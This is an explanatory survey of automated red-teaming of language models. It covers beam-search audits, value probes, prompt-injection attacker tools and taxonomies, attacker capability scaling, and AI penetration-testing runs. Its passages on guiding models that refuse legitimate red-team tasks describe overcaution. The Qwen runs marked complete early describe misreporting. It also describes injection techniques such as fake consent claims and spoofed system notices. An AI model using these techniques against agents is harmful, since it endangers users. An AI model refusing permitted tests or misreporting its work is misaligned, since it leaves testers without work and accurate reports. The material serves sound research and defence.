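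To test the office assistant, the auditor would invent the inbox, the newsletter and the contract email. If the assistant reported the deadline despite the planted instruction, the auditor could go back one message and make a gentler request. The auditor would keep the abandoned branch in its context, but the assistant would have no record of it. Rolling back is easy here because the mailbox exists only as text the auditor wrote.

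Deciding whether to continue or roll back is a form of ranking, even though the auditor never writes down a score. Early auditors made this decision badly. Anthropic found that after a refusal they tended to repeat the request in similar words or apply more pressure, and the target usually kept refusing. The developers rewrote the auditor's instructions to encourage earlier rollbacks.

Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026, when Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, took over its development (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seed scenarios, 38 scoring dimensions and a default limit of 30 turns. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models will sabotage AI research. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*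 describes a similar system, in which auditor agents change a task or its environment, observe the model's response and adapt their next attempt.

### Beam search

Jao and Lampinen took the rollback decision away from the auditor and gave it to beam search, a method that dates back to a speech-recognition system of 1976. In their version, a program holds four live branches, which are unfinished conversations that it may continue. Each turn has three steps:

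1. The auditor writes two candidate messages for each live branch, and the target answers all eight.
2. A ranker scores the eight extended conversations.
3. The program keeps the four with the highest scores and drops the others for good.

Over 12 turns, this takes 4 × 2 × 12 = 96 replies from the target. Continuing every branch from even a single opening would take 8,190.

The program always compares the newest conversations with each other, so it can drop a branch that ranked first on one turn if its continuations look poor on the next. The four conversations it keeps may also all descend from the same earlier message.

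An experimenter can also replace the ranker with a random choice of four, which leaves the program with several branches but no judgement about which are promising.

### The experiment

Jao and Lampinen used Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters as targets. They tested 18 behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), blackmail and disregard for animal welfare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor throughout. They compared Petri with four versions of beam search:

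- One kept branches at random.
- In another, Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and forecast how strongly the target would show the behaviour in the coming turns. The program used the median of three forecasts.
- The remaining two used "Value Probes", which calculate a score from the target's internal activity. They differ only in their training.

Each method had 10 audits for every behaviour and model size, or 2,700 audits in all. This is far more repetition than in the comparisons on the simulated office agent.

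A beam search gets eight replies per turn while a single conversation gets one, so comparing them over an equal number of turns would have put Petri at a disadvantage. Jao and Lampinen therefore ran Petri until it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search. They counted the auditor's and the target's tokens separately and stopped Petri at the later of the two cutoffs, which slightly favours Petri.

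After each audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every exchange from 0 to 1, and the highest score became the result. These are the averages over the 18 behaviours:

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, Expected Value Probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, Max Value Probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
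| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Some behaviours are much easier to draw out than others, so the best comparison takes the difference between two methods' scores on each behaviour and averages it over all 18. On this measure, random beam search beat Petri by 0.24 ± 0.11 at 4B, 0.15 ± 0.10 at 12B and 0.15 ± 0.11 at 27B (95% confidence intervals). Ranking by either probe added a further 0.06 to 0.10 at every size, and the intervals for all six of these gains exclude zero.

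Ranking by Claude Opus 4.8 also beat random choice at the two smaller sizes, by about 0.11 and 0.09. At 27B the gain was 0.04 ± 0.07, which is compatible with no gain or with a gain as large as at the other sizes. This doesn't show that a language model can't rank branches.

### What breadth accounts for

Random beam search accounts for 70 to 80% of the probes' lead over Petri at 4B and about two-thirds at the larger sizes. Jao and Lampinen attribute this part of the gain to breadth and repeated scoring of sibling branches. But random beam search doesn't use scores to choose branches, so repeated scoring can't have helped it.

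Breadth is a better explanation, but random beam search also differs from Petri in not relying on the auditor to decide when to roll back. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes these decisions poorly, part of the 0.15 gain comes from removing them. A useful extra baseline would be eight separate 12-turn conversations, which also take 96 replies. If they did as well as random beam search, the advantage would come from repetition, and branching from a shared opening would be unnecessary.

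The small gain from ranking also depends on the settings. The program keeps four of the eight candidates each turn, so a good branch survives if the ranker places it anywhere in the top four, and random choice would keep it half the time. With one live branch and eight proposals, an audit would still take 96 replies, but the program would keep only one candidate in eight, so ranking would matter much more. A good ranker might then add more than 0.10, and a bad one could make the search fail.

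Random beam search also left little room for improvement, since it already averaged 0.72 to 0.74 out of a maximum of 1. A ranker could help much more against a target that almost never fails.

### How a Value Probe ranks a conversation

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a single score:

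score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *w*₃*h*₃ + …

Here *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the latest exchange, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the weights. The model processes this exchange with the whole conversation in its context, so the activations can also reflect earlier exchanges. Training adjusts only these weights, not the target. Each behaviour and each model size needs its own probe.

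Researchers often use probes to detect something that is already present in a text, such as a false statement. Jao and Lampinen trained theirs to predict the value of a conversation, the discounted sum of rewards defined earlier. The training data are finished audits in which a judge has scored every exchange. Starting from the last exchange and working backwards, the program gives each one the target value

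*V*(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + 0.9 × (the average *V* of the exchanges that followed it)

where *r*(*s*) is the judge's score for the exchange. This calculation is called a backup. The last exchange on a branch has nothing after it, so its value is just its score.

Suppose an audit of the office assistant begins with two exchanges that score 0. The assistant first reports the contract deadline. When the user asks it to tidy up, it then asks which emails it can mark as read. From there the auditor tries two replies. One leads the assistant to mark the contract email as read, for a score of 1, and the other leads it to ask again, for a score of 0. The values are:

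- 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 0)/2 = 0.45 for the assistant's question
- 0 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 for the opening summary

Both exchanges get credit for leading towards the failure, although neither shows any sign of it.

The Expected Value Probe learns from these averages. For the Max Value Probe, the program uses the best continuation instead, which gives 0.9 and 0.81. The Max version did better by 0.04 ± 0.03 at 4B, with no clear difference at the larger sizes. With only two continuations per exchange, the average and the maximum are often close.

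Neither probe's training target exactly matches the experiment's outcome. The target value is a sum, so it is higher when behaviour persists. A conversation with five scores of 0.5 in a row starts with a value of about 2.05, while one with four scores of 0 followed by a 1 starts with a value of 0.66, even though its peak is twice as high. A probe trained on peaks might therefore do better in this experiment.

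Probes can also learn irrelevant features. Earlier in the project, Jao and Lampinen trained simpler probes to distinguish conversations that showed a behaviour from matched ones that didn't. When another language model had written the contrasting replies, the probes scored 0.94 on test pairs made the same way, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On pairs made in other ways they averaged 0.51, probably because they had learned to recognise that model's style. Value Probes have a different training target but could pick up similar shortcuts, so their success in live searches is better evidence than a high score on held-out transcripts.

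### Cost and transfer to other models

A probe adds almost no computation to an audit, because the target already computes the activations when it writes its reply. Claude Opus 4.8 has to read each of the eight candidates three times on each of the 12 turns, which comes to 288 calls per audit. Despite these extra calls, it did no better overall than the probes. The Max Value Probe was within 0.04 of it at every size, and no interval excluded zero. The Expected Value Probe scored 0.05 lower than Opus at 4B and 0.05 higher at 27B.

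The experiment matched tokens only for the auditor and the target, so the 288 calls came on top of the shared budget. It did not test spending the same money on more branches and choosing at random which to keep. It also did not count the initial work of building the probes, which requires a collection of audits with a score for every exchange.

For a well-behaved target, such a collection may contain hardly any failures for a probe to learn from. To get around this, Jao and Lampinen reused audits of the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B. They fed the text of these audits through a larger model without having it write any replies, recorded its activations and trained a new probe on the old scores.

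These transferred probes did as well as probes trained on the target's own audits, with an average difference of at most about 0.01 at 12B and 27B. On Gemma 4 31B, a model from the next generation, both transferred probes scored 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice, and the lead held on 15 of the 18 behaviours.

The weights have to be fitted again for each model, so only the information about which conversations tend to end badly carries over. A developer could therefore prepare probes for a new model from audits of its predecessor, at least within one model family. All the targets were Gemma models, so we don't know whether conversations that worked on a Gemma model would help audit a Claude or GPT model.

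Outside testers often can't use probes, because most commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text. Probes suit open-weight models and developers auditing their own systems. Other testers have to rank branches by reading the conversation, or choose at random which ones to keep.

### The proposals never changed

The experiment separates the effect of breadth from that of explicit ranking, but it doesn't measure how much the guiding model contributes by proposing messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the candidates in every version, including the one that chose between them at random. Breadth may work so well only because most of those candidates were worth trying.

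Other evidence suggests that proposals matter a great deal. In the tests of Intelligent Go-Explore, choosing actions at random hurt performance more than choosing states at random. Proposals also vary with what the auditor has read. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) changed only the reference material given to a Petri auditor, and in one case the score for cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. A direct test would keep the random selection and replace Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a weaker model.

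The scoring method leaves some doubt about the size of all these gains. The judge is told to give credit even when the target only moves towards the behaviour, so an average of 0.72 doesn't mean that 72% of audits ended in failure. Each audit's result is its single highest score, which tends to rise with the number of scored exchanges even if the target behaves no worse. Petri was matched to beam search on tokens but may have had fewer scored exchanges, which could explain part of its deficit. This matters less for the comparison between random choice and ranking, where every version had 96 replies.

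In the main comparison, Jao and Lampinen used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as both auditor and judge. If the model tends to overrate conversations that follow its own plans, all the scores could be too high. This error would mostly cancel out in comparisons between methods, but a ranker that favoured the conversations the model overrates would score better than it should. The tests on Gemma 4 31B somewhat reduce this concern, because Claude Opus 4.8 judged them and the probes still did better than random choice.

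The experiment's largest limitation is that it didn't test agents that use tools. Each move was a message and a reply, and changed nothing outside the conversation. If the office assistant had a working mailbox, every branch would need its own copy of the mailbox. Each reply could also involve several tool calls, which would increase the compute needed to explore many branches and might make a good ranker more valuable.

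Some of the software for such an experiment already exists. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an extension of Petri that audits coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI in a sandbox, with their real system prompts and tools. A beam search that tests agents like these could measure its outcome with programs that check the final state of the files.

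## Why does a guiding model keep returning to the same attacks?

Keeping several branches open, as beam search does, only helps if the branches differ. A guiding model that favours asking the office assistant to tidy up could fill all eight places with politer and blunter versions of that request, and the search would then test only one idea despite its eight branches.

GPT-5 repeated attack templates, and the question-writing model trained by Perez and colleagues repeated the word "invisible". Guiding models repeat themselves for at least three reasons. Language models settle early on an option that has worked, their open-ended answers cluster around a few ideas, and training on success reinforces whatever succeeded first.

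### Settling on an early success

The multi-armed bandit is the standard test of whether a decision-maker tries enough options. The player faces several buttons with unknown average payouts and has a limited number of presses. Exploitation means pressing the best button found so far, and exploration means trying others to learn about them. This is much easier than red-teaming, because the player has a complete list of options and sees each result at once.

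In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave this problem to language models and found that most setups did not explore reliably. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues measured how many different buttons Google's Gemma 2 models tried in 50 presses. With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model tried four on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 6.5. With twenty buttons, the largest models tried nine. Pressing at random would have reached almost all of the ten and about 18 of the twenty. The models stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses because they kept returning to the best one so far.

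The models' written reasoning was correct in 87% of cases, but when it was correct, they still chose the greedy option 64% of the time. Telling a guiding model to explore may therefore not be enough. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action had earned low rewards. If a guiding model did the same, a history full of failed requests to tidy up would make it more likely to try another.

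Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and newer models can do better. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three of them a choice between three options and changed only the options' names. In one version, the model picked a field to farm. The fields had either meaningless names or the names "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which matched the true yields in some runs and reversed them in others. The table shows regret, which is 0 for a model that always picks the best field and 1 for a model that always picks the worst:

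| Model | Meaningless names | Names match yields | Names reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

UCB1, the formula that gives rarely tried options a bonus, does not use the options' names and scored 0.15. Qwen and Gemini matched that score when the names were meaningless. When the names were reversed, Qwen and OLMo mostly kept choosing the field called "Highest" despite its poor yield. Gemini was not misled in this task, but in a clothing recommendation task, misleading garment names raised its regret from 0.15 to 0.56.

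Attack techniques also come with strong associations. A guiding model's training data probably includes many statements that false claims of authority work, and nothing about archiving newsletters, so the model may keep trying such claims against a target that resists them. This is an inference, since these tests involved no attacks. The models also explored much more when rewards were negative than when they were positive, so scoring a failed attack as −1 instead of 0 might make a guiding model more likely to try something else.

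A larger model doesn't necessarily explore better. In *TextBandit* (2025), Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89.2% of the time and Qwen3-8B only 37.5%. But the test asked for answers without reasoning and the larger model kept trying to reason, so the format may explain part of its low score.

### Leaving the choice to a rule

If a tester can list the options, a simple rule can set how much to explore. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten versions of the small model Mistral-7B, each to write attacks on chatbots in one style, such as slang, role play or historical scenarios. A rule picks the style for each attempt based on how a safety classifier judged the target's earlier replies.

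They compared UCB1 with epsilon-greedy, which chose the style with the best record 90% of the time and a random style otherwise. These are the shares of about 100 harmful requests on which at least one attempt succeeded:

| Target | One attempt: epsilon-greedy | One attempt: UCB1 | Ten attempts: epsilon-greedy | Ten attempts: UCB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.5% | 70.2% | 100% | 100% |
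| Vicuna-7B | 71.2% | 63.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.4% | 33.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% | 30.8% | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.2% | 24.0% | 94.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 29.8% | 85.6% | 93.3% |

Neither UCB1 nor epsilon-greedy clearly has the higher success rate. With one attempt per request, UCB1 lowered the success rate by 5 to 8 percentage points on five of the six targets. With ten attempts, it led on three targets, but only on GPT-4o was the lead more than three requests. The test was also lenient, since it counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. On HarmBench, where a trained classifier judged the replies and each request had 20 attempts, epsilon-greedy did better on four of six targets.

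The rules differed more clearly in the styles they chose. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, epsilon-greedy used uncommon dialects in 71% of its attempts, while UCB1 used them in 10% and historical scenarios in 35%. UCB1 was therefore the more exploratory rule here, although the paper sometimes describes epsilon-greedy that way.

Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the chosen styles reveal each model's weaknesses. Yet the two rules most often chose the same style for only one of the four targets whose shares they published. If several styles work about equally well, a rule that explores little will keep choosing whichever did well early. A developer who saw only the epsilon-greedy run might conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo is vulnerable to dialects and overlook the historical scenarios.

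Choosing styles evenly would avoid that mistake, but how many successes it loses depends on the attackers. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the ten trained attackers succeeded on 55.8% of requests when styles were chosen evenly and 58.7% with epsilon-greedy, a difference of three requests. Without the training, the gap was 12 points. The loss was larger in the instruction-choosing experiment by Zymet and colleagues, where exploration gave up about two-thirds of the successes.

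### Techniques that never come up

A guiding model that writes freely isn't limited to listed options, as a rule is, but it tends to produce the same few ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied answers to about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. They found that a model gives similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly, and that different models also give answers similar to each other's. The requests were for ordinary writing, but a request for a new way to mislead an office assistant is just as open-ended.

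Clustering matters because a search has a limited number of proposals. If a technique appears in a share *p* of them, the probability that *n* independent proposals all miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the guiding model uses a technique in 0.1% of its proposals, and the search makes 300 of them, as *T-MAP* did in each environment. The probability of never trying the technique is 0.999^300, or 74%.

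A tester could instead have a program pick the category of attack at random for some of the proposals. Suppose there are 64 categories, the technique is one of them, and the program picks the category for 10% of proposals. The technique's share becomes

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1/64 = 0.0025

and the probability of missing it falls to 48%. If the program picks the category every time, the share is 1/64 and the probability is 0.9%.

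Trying a technique once may not reveal anything, however. The table assumes that this one works in 10% of attempts. To show the cost, it also assumes that the guiding model's own choices succeed 30% of the time and evenly drawn ones 10% of the time:

| Categories drawn evenly | Technique never tried | Technique never succeeds | Expected successes in 300 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| For no proposals | 74% | 97% | 90 |
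| For 10% of proposals | 48% | 93% | 84 |
| For all proposals | 0.9% | 63% | 30 |

Reserving a tenth of the budget loses few successes, but the search will usually still miss the technique. Drawing every category evenly loses two-thirds of the successes in this example, and the search is still more likely than not to record no success with the technique. Finding rare weaknesses reliably takes both more proposals and a more even spread. The loss of successes can be smaller if the guiding model adapts successful attacks to each new category, as it does with MAP-Elites archives.

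Real proposals aren't independent, as the calculation assumes, since a guiding model that reads its own history may avoid old ideas or copy them.

### What a reward for success teaches

Training can make the clustering worse. RL-Hammer and PISmith are tools that use reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to plant instructions in an agent's data. At each step, the attacker writes a group of candidate texts for the same task, and each candidate receives the score

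(*r* − μ) / σ

where *r* is 1 if the agent carried out the planted task and 0 if it didn't, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *r* in the group. Training makes candidates with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Suppose a group has six candidate attacks on the office assistant. Two of them claim that the user's task is already finished, and both succeed. The other four use different techniques and fail. The mean is 1/3 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each success scores +1.41 and each failure −0.71. Training now discourages all four of the other techniques, even if one of them works a third of the time and happened to fail here. The next group will contain more claims that the task is finished, so the other techniques will have fewer chances to succeed and be reinforced.

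*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how this narrowing affects the attacks' usefulness. Developers often retrain an agent on the attacks a search has found, so that it learns to resist them. *PIPETTE* tested both tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

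They then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 other tasks with three attack methods that neither tool had used. According to Zorz (2026), *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the agent to copy correct behaviour. They also tested a tool of their own, PIPETTE-Red, which rewards the attacker for new techniques. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack method hijacked:

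| Agent and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but two of those three differences are only one or two tasks. If chance decided each setup, one of the two tools would do worse in at least three of the four more than half the time. Even the largest gap, 19 against 11 out of 40, is uncertain. If the two sets of results are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points. A task-by-task comparison might narrow that interval.

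The 40 tasks are also unusually hard to defend, because He and colleagues chose ones that simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The evidence that a larger collection makes a worse defence is therefore weak. PISmith's extra 2,850 attacks on Qwen3-4B brought no consistent benefit, which suggests only that a larger collection isn't automatically better.

### New wording, old technique

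Both older tools include measures against repetition. PISmith gives the attacker a bonus for less predictable word choices, but reduces it once attacks start to succeed. RL-Hammer can reward the attacker for writing texts that differ from each other in wording or meaning. Its attacker learned to earn this reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text while using the same technique.

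To tell technique from wording, a tester needs a definition of technique. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, provide one in PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask which other parts of the text the attacker can change to make a model comply. They identify six parts, which give six classes of attack, divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. The table also gives the share of attacks in each class, in 4,663 templates from benchmarks and in a sample of 4,000 from a competition where people attacked a defended email assistant. An attack can belong to several classes:

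| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text appears to come from | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is to a filter | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 14% | 4% |
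| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 8% | 12% |

Suppose the office assistant reads a planted text stating that the user has agreed to have the contract email marked as read. If a guiding model changes only the sender's name, the tone and the length, the text still relies on a false claim of consent. If the model instead disguises the request as a notice from the mail system, the technique has changed, because the text now relies on the assistant's trust in that system. An assistant that has learned to reject false claims of consent may still follow the fake notice.

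The number of attacks in a collection is therefore a poor measure of its variety. The Agent Security Bench benchmark contributes 2,000 templates that use only two of the six classes, while another source contributes 20 templates that cover all six.

Measuring variety by the distance between texts doesn't solve the problem. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together, but meaning mostly reflects the topic and the request rather than the attack technique. Damianakis and Psounis grouped the benchmark templates by their embeddings and compared the groups with the templates' technique labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. An ordinary embedding scored 0.36, and instructing the same model to represent how an attack works raised the score to 0.51.

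Even then, wording strongly influenced the grouping. When two templates from different benchmarks used the same set of techniques, they shared a group in only 0.3% of pairs, compared with 15% for random pairs. A reward based on these distances would often count an old technique as new because it was written in a new benchmark's style.

Wording and technique can't always be separated. PIAtlas counts rewording as an obfuscation technique when it hides the instruction from a filter. A language model assigned the labels, although they agreed closely with one author's own on a sample of 300. Damianakis and Psounis propose that red-teamers search class by class, but they haven't tested whether this finds more. Giving every class equal effort may not be worthwhile, since attackers in the competition rarely used scenario framing, and none of the 13 real incidents the paper analyses involved more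 than three classes.

### Rewarding new techniques

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) described an early way to reward variety. It gave the attacker extra reward for prompts that differed from its earlier ones, as measured by shared words and embeddings. Hong and colleagues reported a wider range of prompts with no loss of effectiveness. But an attacker can still score well on these measures by rewording the same attack.

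PIPETTE-Red tries to reward the technique itself:

1. When an attack works, a small language model writes a general description of how the text redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. The program condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of up to 32 techniques, some of which an attack may combine.
3. A larger language model grades how completely the dictionary explains each new attack. The program converts the grade into a number *E* between 0 and 1.
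4. A successful attack earns a bonus of 1 − *E*, on top of the reward for success. A failed attack earns no bonus, so the attacker gains nothing by writing strange text that doesn't work.
5. Every 25 training steps, the program adds new techniques to the dictionary. It keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by returning to them.

If the office attacker has already claimed that the task is finished, another version of that claim has an *E* near 1 and receives almost no bonus. A working attack that imitates a mail-system notice might have an *E* of 0.25 and receive a bonus of 0.75.

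He et al. used the same grading to check how well each tool's collection explained a type of attack that was new to all the tools. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after 50 of 250 training steps. PIPETTE-Red reached about 0.60. However, nobody has checked the grader against human labels, and PIPETTE-Red was trained on its grades, so part of this lead may reflect what the grader counts as new.

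The bonus doesn't seem to have lowered the success rate. PIPETTE-Red broke 70.54% of the 560 tasks on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama 3.1 8B, more than any other tool on either model. These totals favour it because its settings covered twelve tasks per training step and the other tools' covered four, so it visited each task three times as often. Comparing results per attempt is fairer. PIPETTE-Red made 18,000 attempts on Qwen3-4B and stored 8,299 attacks, or 46%. PISmith stored 45% of its 16,000 attempts, and RL-Hammer 13% of its 32,000. The main drawback of the bonus is the computation needed to describe and grade the successful attacks.

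The better evidence for PIPETTE-Red is that retraining on its attacks left the fewest hijacked tasks in all four setups, 15 of 160 in total, compared with 33 for RL-Hammer and 43 for PISmith. A program decided whether each hijacking succeeded, so the grader's judgement can't have directly inflated this result. But PIPETTE-Red's collections were also the largest and came from more visits to each task, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that variety is the only cause. Giving all three tools the same task schedule and retraining on equal numbers of attacks would show how much the bonus contributes.

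## How much do the findings depend on which model guides the search?

A search that rewards new techniques still gets its proposals from one model. Replacing that model can change the results even if the target, budget and judge stay the same. The new model may be better at finding attacks, refuse to write tests that the old one wrote, or miss different failures.

### The gap between attacker and target

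*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) measured how the success of chatbot jailbreaks depends on the capabilities of the attacking model and the target model. The researchers paired 22 attackers with 29 targets and ran four attack methods, which were PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and the persuasion-based PAP. They tested each pair on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. A jailbreak counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts at a request worked, and the researchers kept the result of each pair's best method. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects.

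An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For a given target, success depended on the capability gap

δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and *a* and *t* are the exam scores of the attacker and the target as fractions. For a typical target in the study, the fitted curve is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × δ − 0.79

The best attackers scored about 0.62. By this formula, such an attacker would succeed on 31% of requests against an equally capable target, but on only 9% against a target that scored 0.80. An attacker that scored 0.80 would succeed on 68% of requests against a target that scored 0.62.

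If a developer keeps the same guiding model while its own products become more capable, success rates could fall because the guide is now weaker relative to its targets, and the developer could wrongly credit its safety training. The evidence that the attacker's capability affects success rates is stronger than the evidence that the target's does, because all the attackers faced the same targets. More capable targets tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, which exam scores don't measure. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect this is because of how Meta trained them for safety.

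Exam scores also poorly predict the skill of a model trained specifically to attack, as with DialTree's small model against Claude Sonnet 4. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that specialised training could break the pattern, but add that attackers trained against one target often do badly against newer ones.

A further experiment kept the attacker in PAIR fixed and changed the judge that scores its attempts during the search. A more capable judge was better at picking the single best prompt, but it hardly changed the share of requests for which at least one of the 25 attempts succeeded. In PAIR, the guiding model's ability therefore seems to matter mainly for writing prompts. Across all the methods, success correlated most strongly with exam scores in social sciences such as psychology, which may mean that good attackers are persuasive. Planning might matter more for an agent with tools,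 but these tests covered only chatbots.

### Tests that the guide won't write

Panfilov and colleagues first fine-tuned every attacker on about 1,500 harmful examples so that it would stop refusing. Their results therefore apply to attackers that cooperate, whereas a commercial model may refuse. Refusals are also why so many earlier studies used Vicuna or Mixtral as the attacker, since both have had little safety training.

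*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a red-teaming agent built by the security firm Dreadnode. An operator states a goal in plain language. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways to transform a prompt, writes a script that runs them, and reports the results. In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said, without giving a rate, that the agent itself sometimes refuses to set up a legitimate test because the model behind it treats the operator's goal as harmful. According to the article, highly aligned models refuse in sensitive areas such as self-harm and weapons of mass destruction.

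Dheekonda and colleagues used one of Moonshot AI's Kimi models as attacker and judge in their case study, a three-hour test of Meta's Llama 4 Scout, to avoid refusals. The reported success rate of 85% should be read with caution. It matches the 573 findings divided by the 674 attacks, but the researchers list only 401 of the attacks as jailbreaks and 20 as partial successes. The other 152 findings have low severity scores and seem to come from attacks that the same table counts as refusals by the target.

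When the guiding model refuses to write tests, an untested area can look safe. Suppose a tester plans 30 attempts to make the office assistant forward passwords, and the guiding model declines to write any of them. The final report shows no failures in this category, just as it would if all 30 tests had run without a failure. In that case, the tester could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 10%, but with no tests, the rate could be anything.

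A partial refusal is harder to notice. The guide might write 30 mild requests, such as asking which accounts have passwords, and the log would list 30 completed tests. Publishing the number of tests planned and run in each category would expose outright refusals, but someone has to read a sample of the proposals to check that they still pursue the goal.

Small changes in a test can determine whether a model can be used to guide the search. Slater and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to audit coding agents for compliance with harmful instructions. Its provider refused the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk when the auditor had no reference material and when it had transcripts, but not when it had a real codebase to work from. The researchers had to leave GPT-5.6 Sol out of that part of the analysis. They also replaced Claude Sonnet 5, their planned judge, because it refused so often.

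A study of penetration testing found no refusals on grounds of content in 400 runs. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models attack the same deliberately weak machine 100 times each. The guiding model was itself the attacking agent and had up to 25 steps per run.

An earlier draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4. Erdem checked the logs and found that all 91 supposed refusals were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers, which had cut short 39 of Claude's runs. Whether a refusal or a server error interrupted a run matters for judging the model, but either one leaves part of the target untested.

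Erdem's result doesn't contradict Dheekonda's account. The instructions described the work as an authorised penetration test, and the program would repeat the authorisation if a model refused in its first two steps. Erdem ran no comparison without this framing. Zero refusals in 100 runs is also compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 3.7%, and newer models may have stricter safeguards. SC Media (2026) reports that guardrails on Claude models blocked Hugging Face when it investigated the attack on its systems by OpenAI's agents, and that it switched to an open model, GLM-5.2. Guardrails can evidently block legitimate defensive work.

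### Four attackers on one machine

Erdem's machine had three weak services. A web shop let attackers run their own database commands, a remote login had an easily guessed password, and a file server let anyone read a file of credentials. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model achieved each result:

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
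|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into the web shop | 69 | 92 | 69 | 44 |
| Broke the remote login | 63 | 92 | 83 | 42 |
| Listed the files on the server | 61 | 85 | 98 | 79 |
| All three | 61 | 85 | 56 | 25 |
| Tried credentials from the server on the remote login | 0 | 0 | 49 | 57 |

Claude's figures are low mainly because of the server errors. Qwen often stopped early. In 52 runs, it marked the attack complete before it had exploited every service.

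Gemini was the most reliable at exploiting all three services, but it never tried the leaked credentials on the remote login. A developer who used only Gemini would learn about three separate weaknesses but miss the route from one to another. The order of attack may explain this. Claude and Gemini usually started with the web shop, and Claude's successful runs reached the file server last, after breaking the login, whereas GPT-4o-mini and Qwen usually started with the file server.

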